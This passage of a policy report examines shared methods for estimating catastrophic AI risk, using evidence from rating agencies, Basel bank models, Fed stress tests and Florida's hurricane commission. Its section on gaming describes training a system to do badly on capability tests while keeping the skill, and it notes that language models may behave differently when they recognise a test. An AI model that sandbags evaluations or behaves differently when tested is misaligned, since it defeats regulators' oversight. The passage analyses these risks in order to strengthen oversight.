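The rating agencies used different methods. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) compared the assumptions of S&P and Moody's on 716 CDOs. S&P used the Gaussian copula, while Moody's replaced each pool with a smaller number of independent assets. Moody's called this number the "diversity score", and it is much like the effective number above. On average, the agencies' default correlations for the same CDO differed by 57% and their default probabilities by 30%.

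Yet their ratings almost always matched. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, both did in 96% of cases, weighted by value. Griffin and colleagues found that each agency tended to raise its ratings above its model's output when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid more for tranches with two ratings. Different methods therefore provided little protection, because competition for customers still led the agencies to similar final ratings.

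### When nobody raises an alarm

A shared mistake about AI safeguards could let every developer pass a limit they should fail. Suppose the limit is $100 million of added harm a year per system, and each of five systems would add $300 million without safeguards. The shared method assumes that filters let through 25% of the harm, so each developer reports $75 million and passes. If the filters really let through 60%, each system adds $180 million and all five should have failed. Together they add $900 million of harm a year instead of the $375 million reported.

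Independent errors would partly cancel in that total. If each estimate were typically off by 50%, the total for five equal systems would typically be off by about 22% if the errors were independent, but by 50% if they were all the same.

Omitting a pathway has a similar effect. Suppose five systems are all over the limit because they can help with a certain kind of attack, and each developer has a 20% chance of leaving that attack out of its risk model. The table compares what happens when the developers overlook it independently, when half of each developer's 20% chance comes from a shared source such as a common list of scenarios, and when they all use one risk model.

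| How developers miss the pathway | Average number that miss it | Chance that all five miss it | Chance that at least one misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 0.03% | 67% |
| Half the chance shared | 1 | 10% | 44% |
| Always together | 1 | 20% | 20% |

If developers share a risk model, the chance that none of them raises an alarm increases from about one in 3,000 to one in five. If only half of the chance of error is shared, it is still one in ten, so developers would have to remove nearly all common sources of error to get most of the protection that independent estimates provide.

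The shared model does better in the last column. With independent methods, at least one developer overlooks the danger two times in three. If that developer never learns what the others found, it may release its system, and one dangerous system may be enough for a catastrophe. Separate methods therefore protect against a missed danger only if one developer's finding leads the others to check their own systems.

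### Why a shared error may be easier to fix

A shared method also gets more scrutiny. Suppose five review teams each have a 30% chance of finding a particular error in a method they examine. If all five independently examine the same method, the chance that at least one finds the error is 83%. If each examines a different method, each error has only a 30% chance of being found. Correcting the shared method also fixes all five estimates at once. Before the crisis, for example, users of the Gaussian copula usually assumed that creditors would recover 40% of what a defaulting company owed them. Afterwards, they assumed lower recoveries in a bad economy and kept the rest of the model. This was quicker than replacing the model, but it happened only after the losses.

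Separate methods can also hide errors that favour the developers using them. If five developers each choose the most favourable defensible baseline, their errors all point the same way, even if they share no numbers. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found something like this at one rating agency. Across 916 CDOs, the AAA tranches were on average 12% larger than the agency's own model implied. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments did worse later. The model was flawed, but its direct output was more accurate than the agency's ratings, so applying it strictly would have done less harm than adjusting its results by discretion.

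This is a good argument for common rules, but it doesn't require a single risk model. A regulator could forbid unexplained adjustments and still ask for more than one calculation.

### Keeping more than one method

If every developer runs the same two or three risk models, their results can be compared under each model. Jackson and colleagues suggest that comparing models with different structures may be the most defensible approach. If each developer could pick one model from the set, most of that comparability would be lost.

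Someone would also have to decide in advance how many models must flag a system to raise an alarm. Suppose each of three models has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system and a 10% chance of flagging a safe one, and their errors are independent. If one flag is enough, the three together miss 0.8% of dangerous systems but flag 27% of safe ones. If two flags are needed, they miss 10% and flag 3%. If the models share their inputs, running three has less advantage over running one.

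The choice of models therefore matters more than their number. Analysts could borrow ancestry weighting from climate science and treat three risk models built on the same benchmark and baseline as one family. They would need each model's documentation to list the sources of its structure and numbers. Language models used to simulate experts would also belong to one family if they shared training data.

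Another option is to require each developer to use a second method of its own choosing as well. The shared method's results would remain fully comparable, and the second method's would serve only as a check. If the second methods were independent and the spreads were those used above, the average gap between five developers' own results and their shared ones would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 on the log scale. Results ten times higher on average from the developers' own methods would therefore be fairly good evidence, though not proof, that the shared method's estimates were too low.

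This check preserves more comparability than letting each developer use a different method, but it takes extra work. A developer could also easily spoil it by adjusting its second method until the two results matched, much as the rating agencies matched each other. Having a separate team submit the second result before seeing the first could help prevent this.

Publishing disagreements does not make risk estimates less comparable. Griffin and colleagues want rating agencies to report their key assumptions, data, methods and any discretionary choices. They found that the agencies' disagreements about a CDO's risk were not reflected in its yield when it was issued, but did predict which agency would later downgrade it more. AI developers could likewise publish the size of a disagreement and the step that caused it, and give any sensitive details only to a regulator.

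## Gaming a shared method

Gaming a method means lowering the estimate without lowering the risk, as a rating agency did when it made AAA tranches larger than its own model implied. A developer that installs better filters lowers both, so it is not gaming anything. Gaming doesn't require lying, and a developer could do it in several ways:

- choosing whichever permitted option gives the lowest number, such as a moving baseline instead of a fixed one
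- picking favourable inputs, such as the lowest of several published damage figures
- training towards the indicator, for example by teaching a filter to block the exact requests in a known test
- stopping just short of a limit, as when a developer keeps a model's loss slightly above an agreed level and gets further ability from reinforcement learning
- classifying a system out of scope, perhaps by calling it a minor update

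Banking has the best evidence on how companies behave when they estimate their own risk, because a high estimate costs a bank a great deal, whereas it has so far cost AI developers little.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Supervisors require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. The amount depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, the sum of its loans after each is multiplied by a risk weight. Because the 1988 rules gave each broad category of loans a fixed weight, a bank could replace safe borrowers with risky ones in the same category and earn more interest without needing extra capital.

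The next set of rules, Basel II, let banks apply to use their own models. A bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates other inputs, including how much it would lose after a default. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans with an average risk weight of 50%, and $5 billion of capital. Its capital ratio is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. If a new model lowers the average weight to 40%, the ratio rises to 12.5%, even though the bank's loans and capital haven't changed.

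The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes a test of how much these models differ, in which 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions assessed the same hypothetical portfolio of governments, banks and companies. The committee assumed that every bank had a capital ratio of 10%, then recalculated the ratio using the median risk weights. The result was within one percentage point of 10% for 22 of the banks. At the extremes, one bank fell to 7.8% and another rose to 11.8%. These figures assume that the banks' other loans were typical, and the differences would be substantially larger if the same deviations applied to all their lending.

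The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. Estimates of the loss after a government default varied most. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Governments rarely default, so the banks had little data.

This test could not show which banks were gaming the rules, because nobody knew the true risk of the portfolio and some outliers had simply applied data on mid-sized companies to very large ones. The Basel Committee also found that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' real-world credit risk weights came from differences in what they owned, and supervisors want to keep that variation.

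### What happened to reported risk in Germany

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults. Of the 1,603 German banks in its data, 45 applied to use internal models after 2007. These banks moved their loans to the models in stages, as supervisors approved each one, so for a time a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not others.

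| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate, 2008–2012 | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The average probabilities come from an earlier draft by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015). Where capital depended on the estimates, reported risk was below actual defaults in all five years, which included a downturn and a recovery.

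Differences between borrowers might explain part of this, so the researchers also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Banks whose required capital depended on the estimate reported a probability of default 22% to 29% lower than other banks did. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Using actual default rates instead of reported ones would have raised the capital required for all these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

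Banks understated risk most where they had the most to gain, for example when they had little spare capital. They also understated it more under the advanced version of the approach, which left more to their discretion. They charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

However, Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimates for existing loans when the new approach began to apply to them. The problem was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. They say their study is not about outright fraud, and they think the reform changed banks' incentives in a way that made the models perform worse. Other explanations are possible, but the same-company comparison and the link with incentives make it unlikely that innocent error is the whole explanation.

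The models that supervisors had approved ranked borrowers by risk of default more accurately than the other models did, but they set the overall level of risk too low. A regulator who tested an AI risk method only by checking whether it ranked systems correctly would miss this kind of gaming.

Supervisors approved a bank's model only after the bank had used it for at least three years, and the bank had to validate it every year afterwards. But many banks had more than a hundred models with thousands of parameters, far more than outsiders could examine closely.

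### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Lowering its own estimate to $50 billion would not reduce that figure.

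The floor does not stop a bank from gaming its figure down from $90 billion to $75 billion. It also removes the reward for real improvements once a bank's figure is below the floor. The standard weights have to be roughly right, or the floor will be set at the wrong level.

The Basel Committee had earlier considered setting floors under individual inputs and publishing benchmarks for them. It worried that benchmarks might look like "safe harbour" estimates and that risk weights might fall generally. A cautious bank that saw a benchmark lower than its own estimate could reasonably conclude it was holding too much capital. A published default for AI safeguards could have the same effect on a developer whose own tests gave a worse result.

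National rules can also weaken a common floor. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* describes the implementation of the new rules as fragmented. It compares EU, UK and US rules with the Basel text in eight areas, including the output floor.

### One model for every bank

The US Federal Reserve's stress test uses the Fed's own models, rather than banks' own estimates, to project how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets take the test every year, and those with $100 billion to $250 billion generally take it every other year.

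A bank's result helps set its capital requirement. Suppose its capital ratio starts at 12% and would fall to 9% in the recession, and it plans to pay dividends equal to 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. It must then hold a buffer of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5% on top of the basic minimum. The largest banks must also run their own tests using the Federal Reserve's scenarios, so supervisors get a second estimate.

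Banks cannot choose the inputs to the main stress test, but if they know how the model works, they can change what they own to suit it. For years the Federal Reserve published only some information about its models, partly to prevent this. In November 2025, its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* proposed publishing full documentation every year and inviting comments on scenarios and on important changes to the models.

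The case for publishing the regulator's models is that a bank could see how much capital each line of business would require, plan further ahead and perhaps lend more. Publication also makes the regulator more accountable, since the models determine how much capital banks must hold and outsiders can't correct errors in models they haven't seen. Secrecy may not work very well anyway, because banks see their results every June and those with large modelling teams can infer some of what is kept secret.

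The argument against publishing the model is that banks can then see where it is wrong. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a recession, but the model projects only 4% for one of them. A bank that moves $50 billion from the other kind into that one cuts its projected losses by $1 billion without becoming any safer. If many banks do the same, they will all hold the same kind of loan when the recession comes, and they will all lose more than the model projected.

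Public comments would catch some errors, but probably not evenly. Banks have a strong reason to report mistakes that overstate their losses and very little reason to report ones that understate them. If most comments come from banks, years of corrections could push projected losses down even if every correction is right.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that new ones could reflect public feedback on the models. Its board voted 6–1 on 30 September to adopt the stress test reforms (Campbell, 2026). The board will also average results over two years, so a bank with results of 3% and then 5% gets 4%. This makes requirements steadier, as the Federal Reserve (2026) intended, but a real jump in risk has only half its effect in the first year.

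The argument for publishing AI tests is weaker than the argument for publishing bank models. Moving $50 billion between kinds of loan to game a model is slow and costly, whereas a developer can train a filter on published test requests quite cheaply. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure. A regulator could publish the structure of a risk model and the reasons for its inputs, but show the test items only to independent evaluators.

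### How far an AI estimate can move

Suppose a shared method adopted the structure of the cyber model by Anterola and colleagues but let each developer choose the values. The table starts with their estimate for giving the public access to a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Each later row adds one favourable choice to those above it.

| Choice | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| The original values | $67.9bn |
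| Chance of taking over a company's network comes from multiplying stages (0.084), not from the simulated attack (0.60) | $52.4bn |
| Baseline comes from losses reported to the FBI ($16.6bn), not from surveys and security spending ($500bn) | $1.7bn |
| Defenders' use of AI cancels all the extra harm from low-skilled attackers | $0.09bn |

The estimate falls more than 700-fold, to less than a tenth of a $1 billion limit. The first two changes use published figures, and the third is an assumption that is hard to disprove. A shared method could forbid the FBI baseline, which Anterola and colleagues reject because it would substantially understate the harm. Rules for safeguards are harder to write, because Anterola and colleagues consider their evidence weakest on how much different forms of release affect harm.

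Developers could also game a shared method through their choice of test settings. On the simulated network attack, a tenfold larger computing budget improved results by up to 59%. A system that scores 50 with the larger budget might therefore score only 31 with the smaller one, and pass if the limit were 40. The result also depends on the test harness, the software that gives a system its tools and tracks its work.

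A developer could also test a system with several harnesses and report only the lowest score. Suppose the system completes an attack in 20% of attempts with any of five permitted harnesses. A test of ten attempts with one harness has an 11% chance of recording no successes. If the developer runs that test with each of the five and reports the lowest score, the chance of reporting no successes rises to 43%. Developers could not do this if they had to register their settings in advance and report every run.

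Leaking a capability test raises a system's estimated risk, while leaking a safeguard test can lower it. If the answers to a hacking benchmark get into the training data, the system's score rises and so does its estimated risk. If the requests used to test a filter leak, the developer can train the filter to block those requests and few others, and the estimated risk falls. To game a capability test, a developer trying to look safe would have to make the system do badly on it while keeping the underlying skill, perhaps by training the system to refuse tasks in that format.

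Saturated tests are easier to exploit because a developer can make its system far more capable without raising the estimate. Low scores can also mislead, because language models may behave differently if they recognise a test and, as Jackson and colleagues note, can fail in ways that hide the error.

### Whether sharing a method makes gaming easier

Developers who share a method can all exploit the same weaknesses. If one developer finds a weakness, others can copy how it was exploited or learn about it from former employees or consultants who move between companies. The estimates then all become too low at the same time.

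A shared method leaves developers fewer choices to exploit. Suppose an estimate depends on six choices, each with two defensible options that change the result by a factor of 1.5. A developer that always takes the lower option gets a figure about 11 times lower than one that always takes the higher. If a shared method settles four of the six choices, the largest possible difference falls to a factor of 2.25.

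Private methods are also harder to check. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold. With a shared method, a reviewer who has examined one company's estimate can quickly spot anything odd in the next.

The banking evidence mostly supports a shared method. German banks understated risk more when they had more discretion, but banks could also game the fixed risk weights of 1988 by choosing which loans to make. A shared method can largely prevent developers from lowering an estimate by adjusting the calculation, but not from designing a system to suit the method. Changing the tests frequently is probably the best protection against that. On balance, a shared method should be harder to game than private ones, though successful gaming would do more damage because it could affect every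 estimate.

### Comparing the counter-measures

Secret test items work best against training towards the indicator. An evaluator can test a filter on 40 published requests and 40 secret ones of similar difficulty. If the filter blocks 38 of the published requests but only 24 of the secret ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the system runs on the developer's servers, the items do not stay secret for long, because the developer can record what the evaluator asks. The evaluator therefore needs either new items for each test or control of the computers that run the system. Secret items do not stop developers from choosing favourable baselines or damage figures.

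Random assignment of reviewers prevents developers from choosing a lenient one. Suppose the estimates of five honest, unbiased reviewers vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 log scale. A developer that can choose the lowest estimate will on average get a figure nearly four times too low. Companies in Flanders did something similar when they failed to get a permit and asked another expert to repeat the calculation. If reviewers are right on average, randomly assigning them would keep the estimates right on average too. But qualified reviewers are scarce, and those who hope to work for a developer later may be lenient no matter who assigns them. Nuclear peer review bars people from reviewing their own work, which is useful but does not remove the incentive to please a future client or employer.

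Floors limit the damage from gaming that nobody detects. Suppose a standard calculation gives $100 million of added harm for each of two systems, and both developers' own estimates are $30 million. Developer A's estimate is right, but developer B has gamed its estimate, and its system's true figure is $90 million. With a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, both must report $72.5 million. B's figure is then a fifth too low instead of two thirds, but A's is more than twice the true risk. A floor is a good temporary measure while regulators cannot yet tell which estimates have been gamed. They could lower it for developers whose safeguards pass an independent test.

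Of these measures, only checks against outcomes can show that an estimate was wrong, but they need enough outcomes. If a bank puts the yearly chance of default at 1.8% for each of 100 loans, it should expect about two defaults. If defaults are independent, three or more would occur 27% of the time even if the estimate were correct. With 10,000 loans, 270 defaults instead of the expected 180 would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low, although a recession could cause many defaults at once. Behn and colleagues could see a pattern because they pooled tens of thousands of loans over five years.

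AI regulators could collect hundreds of small forecasts from several developers, such as how many users will get past a filter each month, how many accounts they will have to ban for attempted cyberattacks, or how well novices will do in a laboratory trial. If a developer's predictions were typically half of what happened, the regulator could double the corresponding inputs in its next risk estimate. This would make low predictions pointless. But some outcomes depend on the developer's own monitoring, and a developer that monitors less will find less misuse, so outsiders would have to do some of the counting.

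A regulator can also look at what companies do when capital or permission to release is not at stake. The interest rates the German banks charged were a better guide to risk than the probabilities they reported. Behn and colleagues also found less underreporting for the very few borrowers with public credit ratings, perhaps because supervisors could easily compare a bank's estimate with the rating. AI developers advertise to customers how skilled their systems are at hacking and laboratory science. If a developer sells a system as an expert at finding software flaws but assigns it little cyber uplift in its risk estimate, the regulator should ask why.

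## Who should own and update a shared method

Secret tests, randomly assigned reviewers and floors all need somebody to run them. If developers adopt a shared method, somebody must also write it, keep its data, and decide what happens when a system's estimate is too high. In nuclear power, professional societies, plant owners, outside reviewers and a regulator divide this work, but AI has no such arrangement yet.

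### Dividing the work

| Job | What it involves for AI | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | Choosing scenarios, baselines, tests and formulas | Developers write rules that suit their own systems |
| Keeping the data | Collecting incident reports, test results and misuse figures | A company leaves out incidents that make it look bad |
| Running the method | Estimating the risk from a particular system | An outsider without full access misses what the system can do |
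| Reviewing its use | Checking inputs and repeating parts of the calculation | Reviewers approve work that they or their clients did |
| Deciding what follows | Setting limits and ordering safeguards | Officials adjust the estimate to get the decision they want |

Suppose one regulator does all five jobs, its limit is $100 million of added harm a year, and the estimate for a popular system is $120 million. The regulator could raise the limit, which everyone would notice. It could also lower the method's default for the share of harm that gets past filters from 0.6 to 0.45, which would reduce the estimate to $90 million and attract much less attention. If a separate body wrote the method, the regulator would have to make any exception for the system openly.

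Some participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought developers should build at least the baseline risk models, while outside evaluators validate, challenge or extend them using independent information. Participants also raised the point that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. They wanted a trusted third party outside both government and industry to hold the data, and pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. NASA is a government agency, but it does not regulate airlines, and independence from the regulator may matter most.

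Participants also suggested legal protection for anyone who discloses a risk in good faith before a fix exists. Without it, a developer that finds a new danger has a strong reason to keep quiet. The protection would have to be narrow, or a developer could avoid liability for a reckless release by disclosing the danger first.

### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida separates most of these jobs and accepts several competing hurricane loss models. After Hurricane Andrew caused heavy losses and several insurers failed, legislators created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, which evaluates the computer models that insurers use to justify their prices. One purpose, according to Florida Statutes section 627.0628, is "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". Insurers must use an accepted model when they ask the state to approve home insurance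 rates, and they may not adjust its results.

The models simulate a large number of possible hurricanes, estimate the damage each would do to buildings, and work out what insurers would pay. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains 38 standards for them, in six groups that range from meteorology to software. Companies choose their own equations, but they all fill in the same forms, which include expected losses by ZIP code and comparisons with real claims. The review works like this:

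1. A company submits evidence that its model meets each standard, and the commission tells it what is missing.
2. A professional team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists visits the company. The team inspects data and code and supervises live runs of the model, so that the company cannot recalibrate it just to produce desirable results.
3. The company explains its trade secrets to the commission in a closed meeting. It hands out numbered copies and collects them before anyone leaves.
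4. The commission votes in public on the standards. A model that fails one standard fails altogether, and unless an appeal succeeds, the company must wait for the next edition.

The commission's professional team may tell a company that its model does not comply, but may not tell it how to fix the model, so the team never reviews its own advice. The commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the company Verisk records a four-day visit in March 2025 and a further session on 3 April.

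Modelling companies refused to reveal their secrets at public meetings because their competitors were in the audience, a problem AI developers share. Legislators therefore exempted discussions of those secrets from the state's open-meetings law, and the companies then had to show the reviewers everything relevant in closed meetings.

The state also has its own public model. Under Florida Statutes section 627.06281, insurers supply loss data for this model, which the commission reviews by the same standards as the private ones. The insurance regulator uses it to check companies' requests, so the regulator does not depend entirely on the estimates they submit. The commission does not set prices, but it does two of the five jobs, since it both writes the standards and judges whether models meet them.

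### How well the commission works

Hurricane models that have passed the same review still produce different loss estimates. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) compares seven accepted models. They all start from the same storm records, but in an average ZIP code in 2021 the standard deviation of their loss estimates was 31% of the mean. If such estimates are lognormally distributed, the highest of seven would typically be about 2.3 times the lowest. Heitfield attributes the differences mainly to the modellers' assumptions and judgements.

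That spread is still small for risk assessment. Its standard deviation is about 0.13 on a base-10 log scale, compared with about 0.65 for the ammonia teams' accident frequencies after the organisers had standardised the facts. The commission is only partly responsible, because hurricane modellers also have storm records going back to the 1850s and many insurance claims. AI developers who copied Florida's rules without comparable data should expect much larger differences.

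Accepting several models also lets insurers choose among them. Heitfield found that homeowners paid more where the models disagreed more, and estimates that 10% less disagreement would have saved a typical household $50 to $90 in 2021. Insurers may charge extra when they are unsure of the risk, or they may justify higher prices by submitting whichever model predicts the highest losses. The data are consistent with both explanations. AI developers would want the lowest estimate, and they could choose it if a regulator let them pick any one of the accepted models. Heitfield suggests that regulators could require a blend of several models.

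Acceptance proves little under the commission's own definitions. It calls a model "accurate" if it meets the standards, and "reliable" if repeated runs give statistically similar results without known bias. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017) calls such models "politically stylized views" of a problem that science cannot settle, because modellers choose among conflicting theories partly by the outcomes they prefer. Weinkle (2013), in *The Prediction Racket*, argues that Florida's officials turn to models to reduce uncertainty and end up describing ever more risk. These criticisms are good reasons not to call an accepted estimate the true risk, but weaker reasons to abolish the review, since modellers would make the same choices without it and fewer people would see them.

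A dispute in 2007 tested whether the commission could handle a new method. The modelling company RMS submitted a model that added a five-year forecast, based on experts' opinions, to the usual historical average. The professional team could not verify that the model met all the standards, and RMS withdrew it to make changes, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). A commission member told Claims Journal (2007) that the number of unmet standards had caused "fundamental concern". RMS called the standards "outdated" and said expert hurricane researchers agreed that storms would remain unusually frequent for at least ten years. It advised insurers to manage their risk with the five-year forecast and use the historical version, once certified, for compliance, which meant they could hold two different estimates of the same risk.

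The forecast was for at least 11 hurricanes to strike the United States by the end of 2010, but only four did, and none of them hit Florida, as St. John reported in *Florida Insurers rely on dubious storm model*. RMS replied that one quiet period did not disprove its method. If hurricanes arrive independently and 11 was the expected number, the chance of four or fewer was only about 1.5%. Using the long-run average of a little under two a year, the chance was still only roughly 6%. The result favours the historical average but isn't conclusive. The commission's standards kept the forecast out of the models that insurers could cite in their rate requests, though they could also have excluded a better forecast. The forecast may still have raised prices. St. John reports that premiums jumped along with the changes RMS had prompted. RMS had also recommended the five-year version to reinsurers,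 which insure the insurers, and Heitfield notes that reinsurers' use of models can affect what homeowners pay.

The commission is also vulnerable to neglect. The state's Chief Financial Officer fills five of its twelve seats, and in November 2025 all five were empty, including those reserved for experts in meteorology and statistics. The professional team still had specialists in both fields, but the commissioners who vote on models were less able to question its advice. An AI commission would be less vulnerable if several institutions shared the appointments.

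### Comparing the candidates

An AI version of this commission could belong to several kinds of organisation. The table gives rough judgements of their strengths.

| Owner | Expertise | Independence | Access to AI systems | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies (ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC) | Strong on risk management, thin on catastrophic AI risk | Moderate, since companies supply many experts | None of their own | Years | High |
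| Industry body (Frontier Model Forum) | High | Low | High, through its members | Months | Low outside the industry |
| Regulator (EU AI Office) | Moderate | High from companies, lower from politics | Legal powers | Months to years | High in the EU |
| Government institutes (UK AISI, US CAISI) | High in testing | High from companies, lower from politics | Mostly by agreement | Weeks to months | Moderate |
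| Scientific panel like the IPCC | High | Depends on governments' role | None of its own | Years | High internationally |

None of the standards bodies appears to have issued a common method for estimating catastrophic AI risk by late 2026, though several have parts of one. ISO and IEC, which write international standards, published guidance on AI risk management in 2023, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that it mainly addresses narrow AI systems. CEN-CENELEC, their European counterpart, has focused on the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. A standards body could make a method widely acceptable, but it would struggle to write one before developers have good examples to copy.

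The Frontier Model Forum and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both publish technical guidance that they can revise quickly. The Forum's member companies know their systems best, but they would be writing the rules for their own estimates. AISI has tested several companies' safeguards, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models. Such institutes are well placed to keep test items secret and run a reference calculation. But if access is voluntary, a company that dislikes the results can cooperate less next time.

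The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It could compare the risk reports developers send it and enforce limits, and those powers are a good reason for somebody else to write the method.

The IPCC synthesises research from independently developed climate models and runs none of its own. Jackson and colleagues' participants liked this structure but noted that the panel's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that want low estimates, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. Such understatement is not always a fault, since in 2021 the IPCC had good evidence that the models projecting the most warming were wrong. But an AI panel would have much less evidence for deciding which high estimates to discount, and developers and governments would have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to prefer low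 ones.

Broad participation makes a method more legitimate but gives more people a chance to delay or weaken it. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems of AI risk management by cause, which suggests where broad participation is worth the delay. A scientific panel suits questions without a scientific consensus, such as how test scores relate to real attacks. Standards bodies have the relevant experience when AI practice conflicts with established risk management. A regulator is the obvious choice when a company does not follow a practice that everyone agrees on.

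Florida's division of labour seems the best starting point. A small commission with members from several of these bodies could set common standards for risk models. Developers would run the accepted models, institutes such as AISI would keep the data and audit the results, and regulators would decide how to act on them. The main weakness is that the commission would need authority in more than one country, whereas a single legislature could authorize Florida's.

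### Europe's "state of the art"

The EU already has a legal way to update a method without rewriting the law. Its Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling but does not say what qualifies. The think tank interface explains that rules this general leave companies unsure how to comply, but more specific rules become obsolete.

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, propose a way to decide. They argue that developers' own practice should not determine the state of the art, because the wider community of experts has to validate it. A measure would have to meet three criteria:

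- availability, meaning that developers can feasibly adopt it
- proportionality, meaning that its benefits justify its burden, with more demanding measures where risks are high or uncertain
- verifiability, meaning that independent experts can examine it

Anyone could submit a better measure. The AI Office would assess it, with help from the EU's Scientific Panel if necessary, and announce any change. The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) adds that the office should keep a public register of current measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Developers could then find the current method in one place.

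The criteria suit tests and safeguards better than risk models. The memo's criteria include reproducible results where empirical testing is involved, but a risk model could be feasible, cheap and reproducible and still understate the risk tenfold. For risk models, the AI Office could also require developers to check the models' predictions about intermediate steps against trials.

Under the proposal, the AI Office would also both decide what counts as the state of the art and enforce it. The Scientific Panel would provide some separation between these roles, especially if it published its advice and the office had to explain any departure from it.

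### When to update

Florida revises its standards for hurricane models every two years. The 2025 edition took effect in November 2025, and the commission will vote on models between May and July 2027. A model that passes keeps its acceptance until November 2029. This schedule suits hurricanes, which change slowly. An AI developer that released a system every three months would release about six between November 2025 and the first vote.

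Florida has faster rules for changes between editions. A company that finds a difference between the model it supplies to insurers and the one the commission accepted must report it. What happens next depends on how much the difference affects expected losses, with similar limits for extreme losses:

| Largest effect on expected losses in any ZIP code | Consequence |
|---|---|
| None | The company documents the difference, and acceptance continues |
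| Up to 1% | The company has 14 days to correct the model, or the commission suspends acceptance |
| More than 1% | The commission suspends acceptance at once, and withdraws it if the company has not corrected the model in 60 days |

Changes that do not affect the Florida results can be accepted even faster. On 20 June 2025, Moody's asked the commission to accept an updated software platform, and the commission replied by letter six days later.

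AI regulators could copy these tiers but not the 1% limit, because two expert panels' estimates for the same system might easily differ by a factor of two. A more useful rule would require a new review when a change at least doubles or halves an estimate, or moves it across a limit.

Most participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop agreed that risk models should be updated in response to new evidence, not just on a fixed schedule. Their examples included the release of a much more capable system, a new kind of attack and the failure of an important assumption. A fixed schedule can leave a method out of date when AI changes quickly and waste effort when little has changed. To notice when an assumption fails, the people maintaining a risk model would list each assumption with its evidence and their confidence in it.

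If the method were updated immediately after every event, two developers who assessed their systems a month apart might use different versions, and nobody could compare their estimates directly. The owner could instead release ordinary changes together in a numbered version every three months, and make an emergency change only when the current version would probably lead to a wrong decision. Units, baselines and reporting forms could stay fixed for several years, while tests and input values changed more often.

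Developers should not control the order in which the method is changed. They would have good reason to promptly submit evidence that lowers risk estimates and to dispute evidence that raises them, so the estimates could drift downward even if every change were justified. Applying the same deadline to both kinds of evidence would help.

### Restating old estimates

When a method changes, a new estimate may be higher because the system is more dangerous or because the calculation is different. Florida requires a company to compare the results of its old and new hurricane models and explain the changes, which can be large. When the commission accepted a new RMS model in 2011, Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the model had redrawn the state's map of hurricane risk. The new results cast doubt on the belief that inland property was safer than coastal property, a belief on which many insurers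 had built their business.

As with revised scenario lists, AI evaluators could run each new version of the method on several older systems. In this invented example, the figures are added harm per year:

| System | Method version 1 | Method version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, released last year | $40m | $90m |
| B, released last year | $50m | $60m |
| C, new | Not run | $120m |

Under version 2, C is a third more dangerous than A, but someone who compared C's published estimate with A's old one would think it was three times as dangerous. Evaluators cannot convert the old estimates with a single multiplier, because version 2 raised A's by 125% and B's by 20%, which reversed their order. They therefore need to preserve the older systems, their safeguards and the test software. That would be difficult for a retired system unless its developer had agreed to keep a copy.

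A change of method can also push systems already in use over a limit. Dutch officials have sometimes delayed making new risk calculations compulsory because of how the calculations would affect existing buildings. An AI regulator could publish the revised estimates at once and give developers a fixed period to improve their safeguards. It should not keep an old method in force to avoid inconvenient results.

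### Antitrust law

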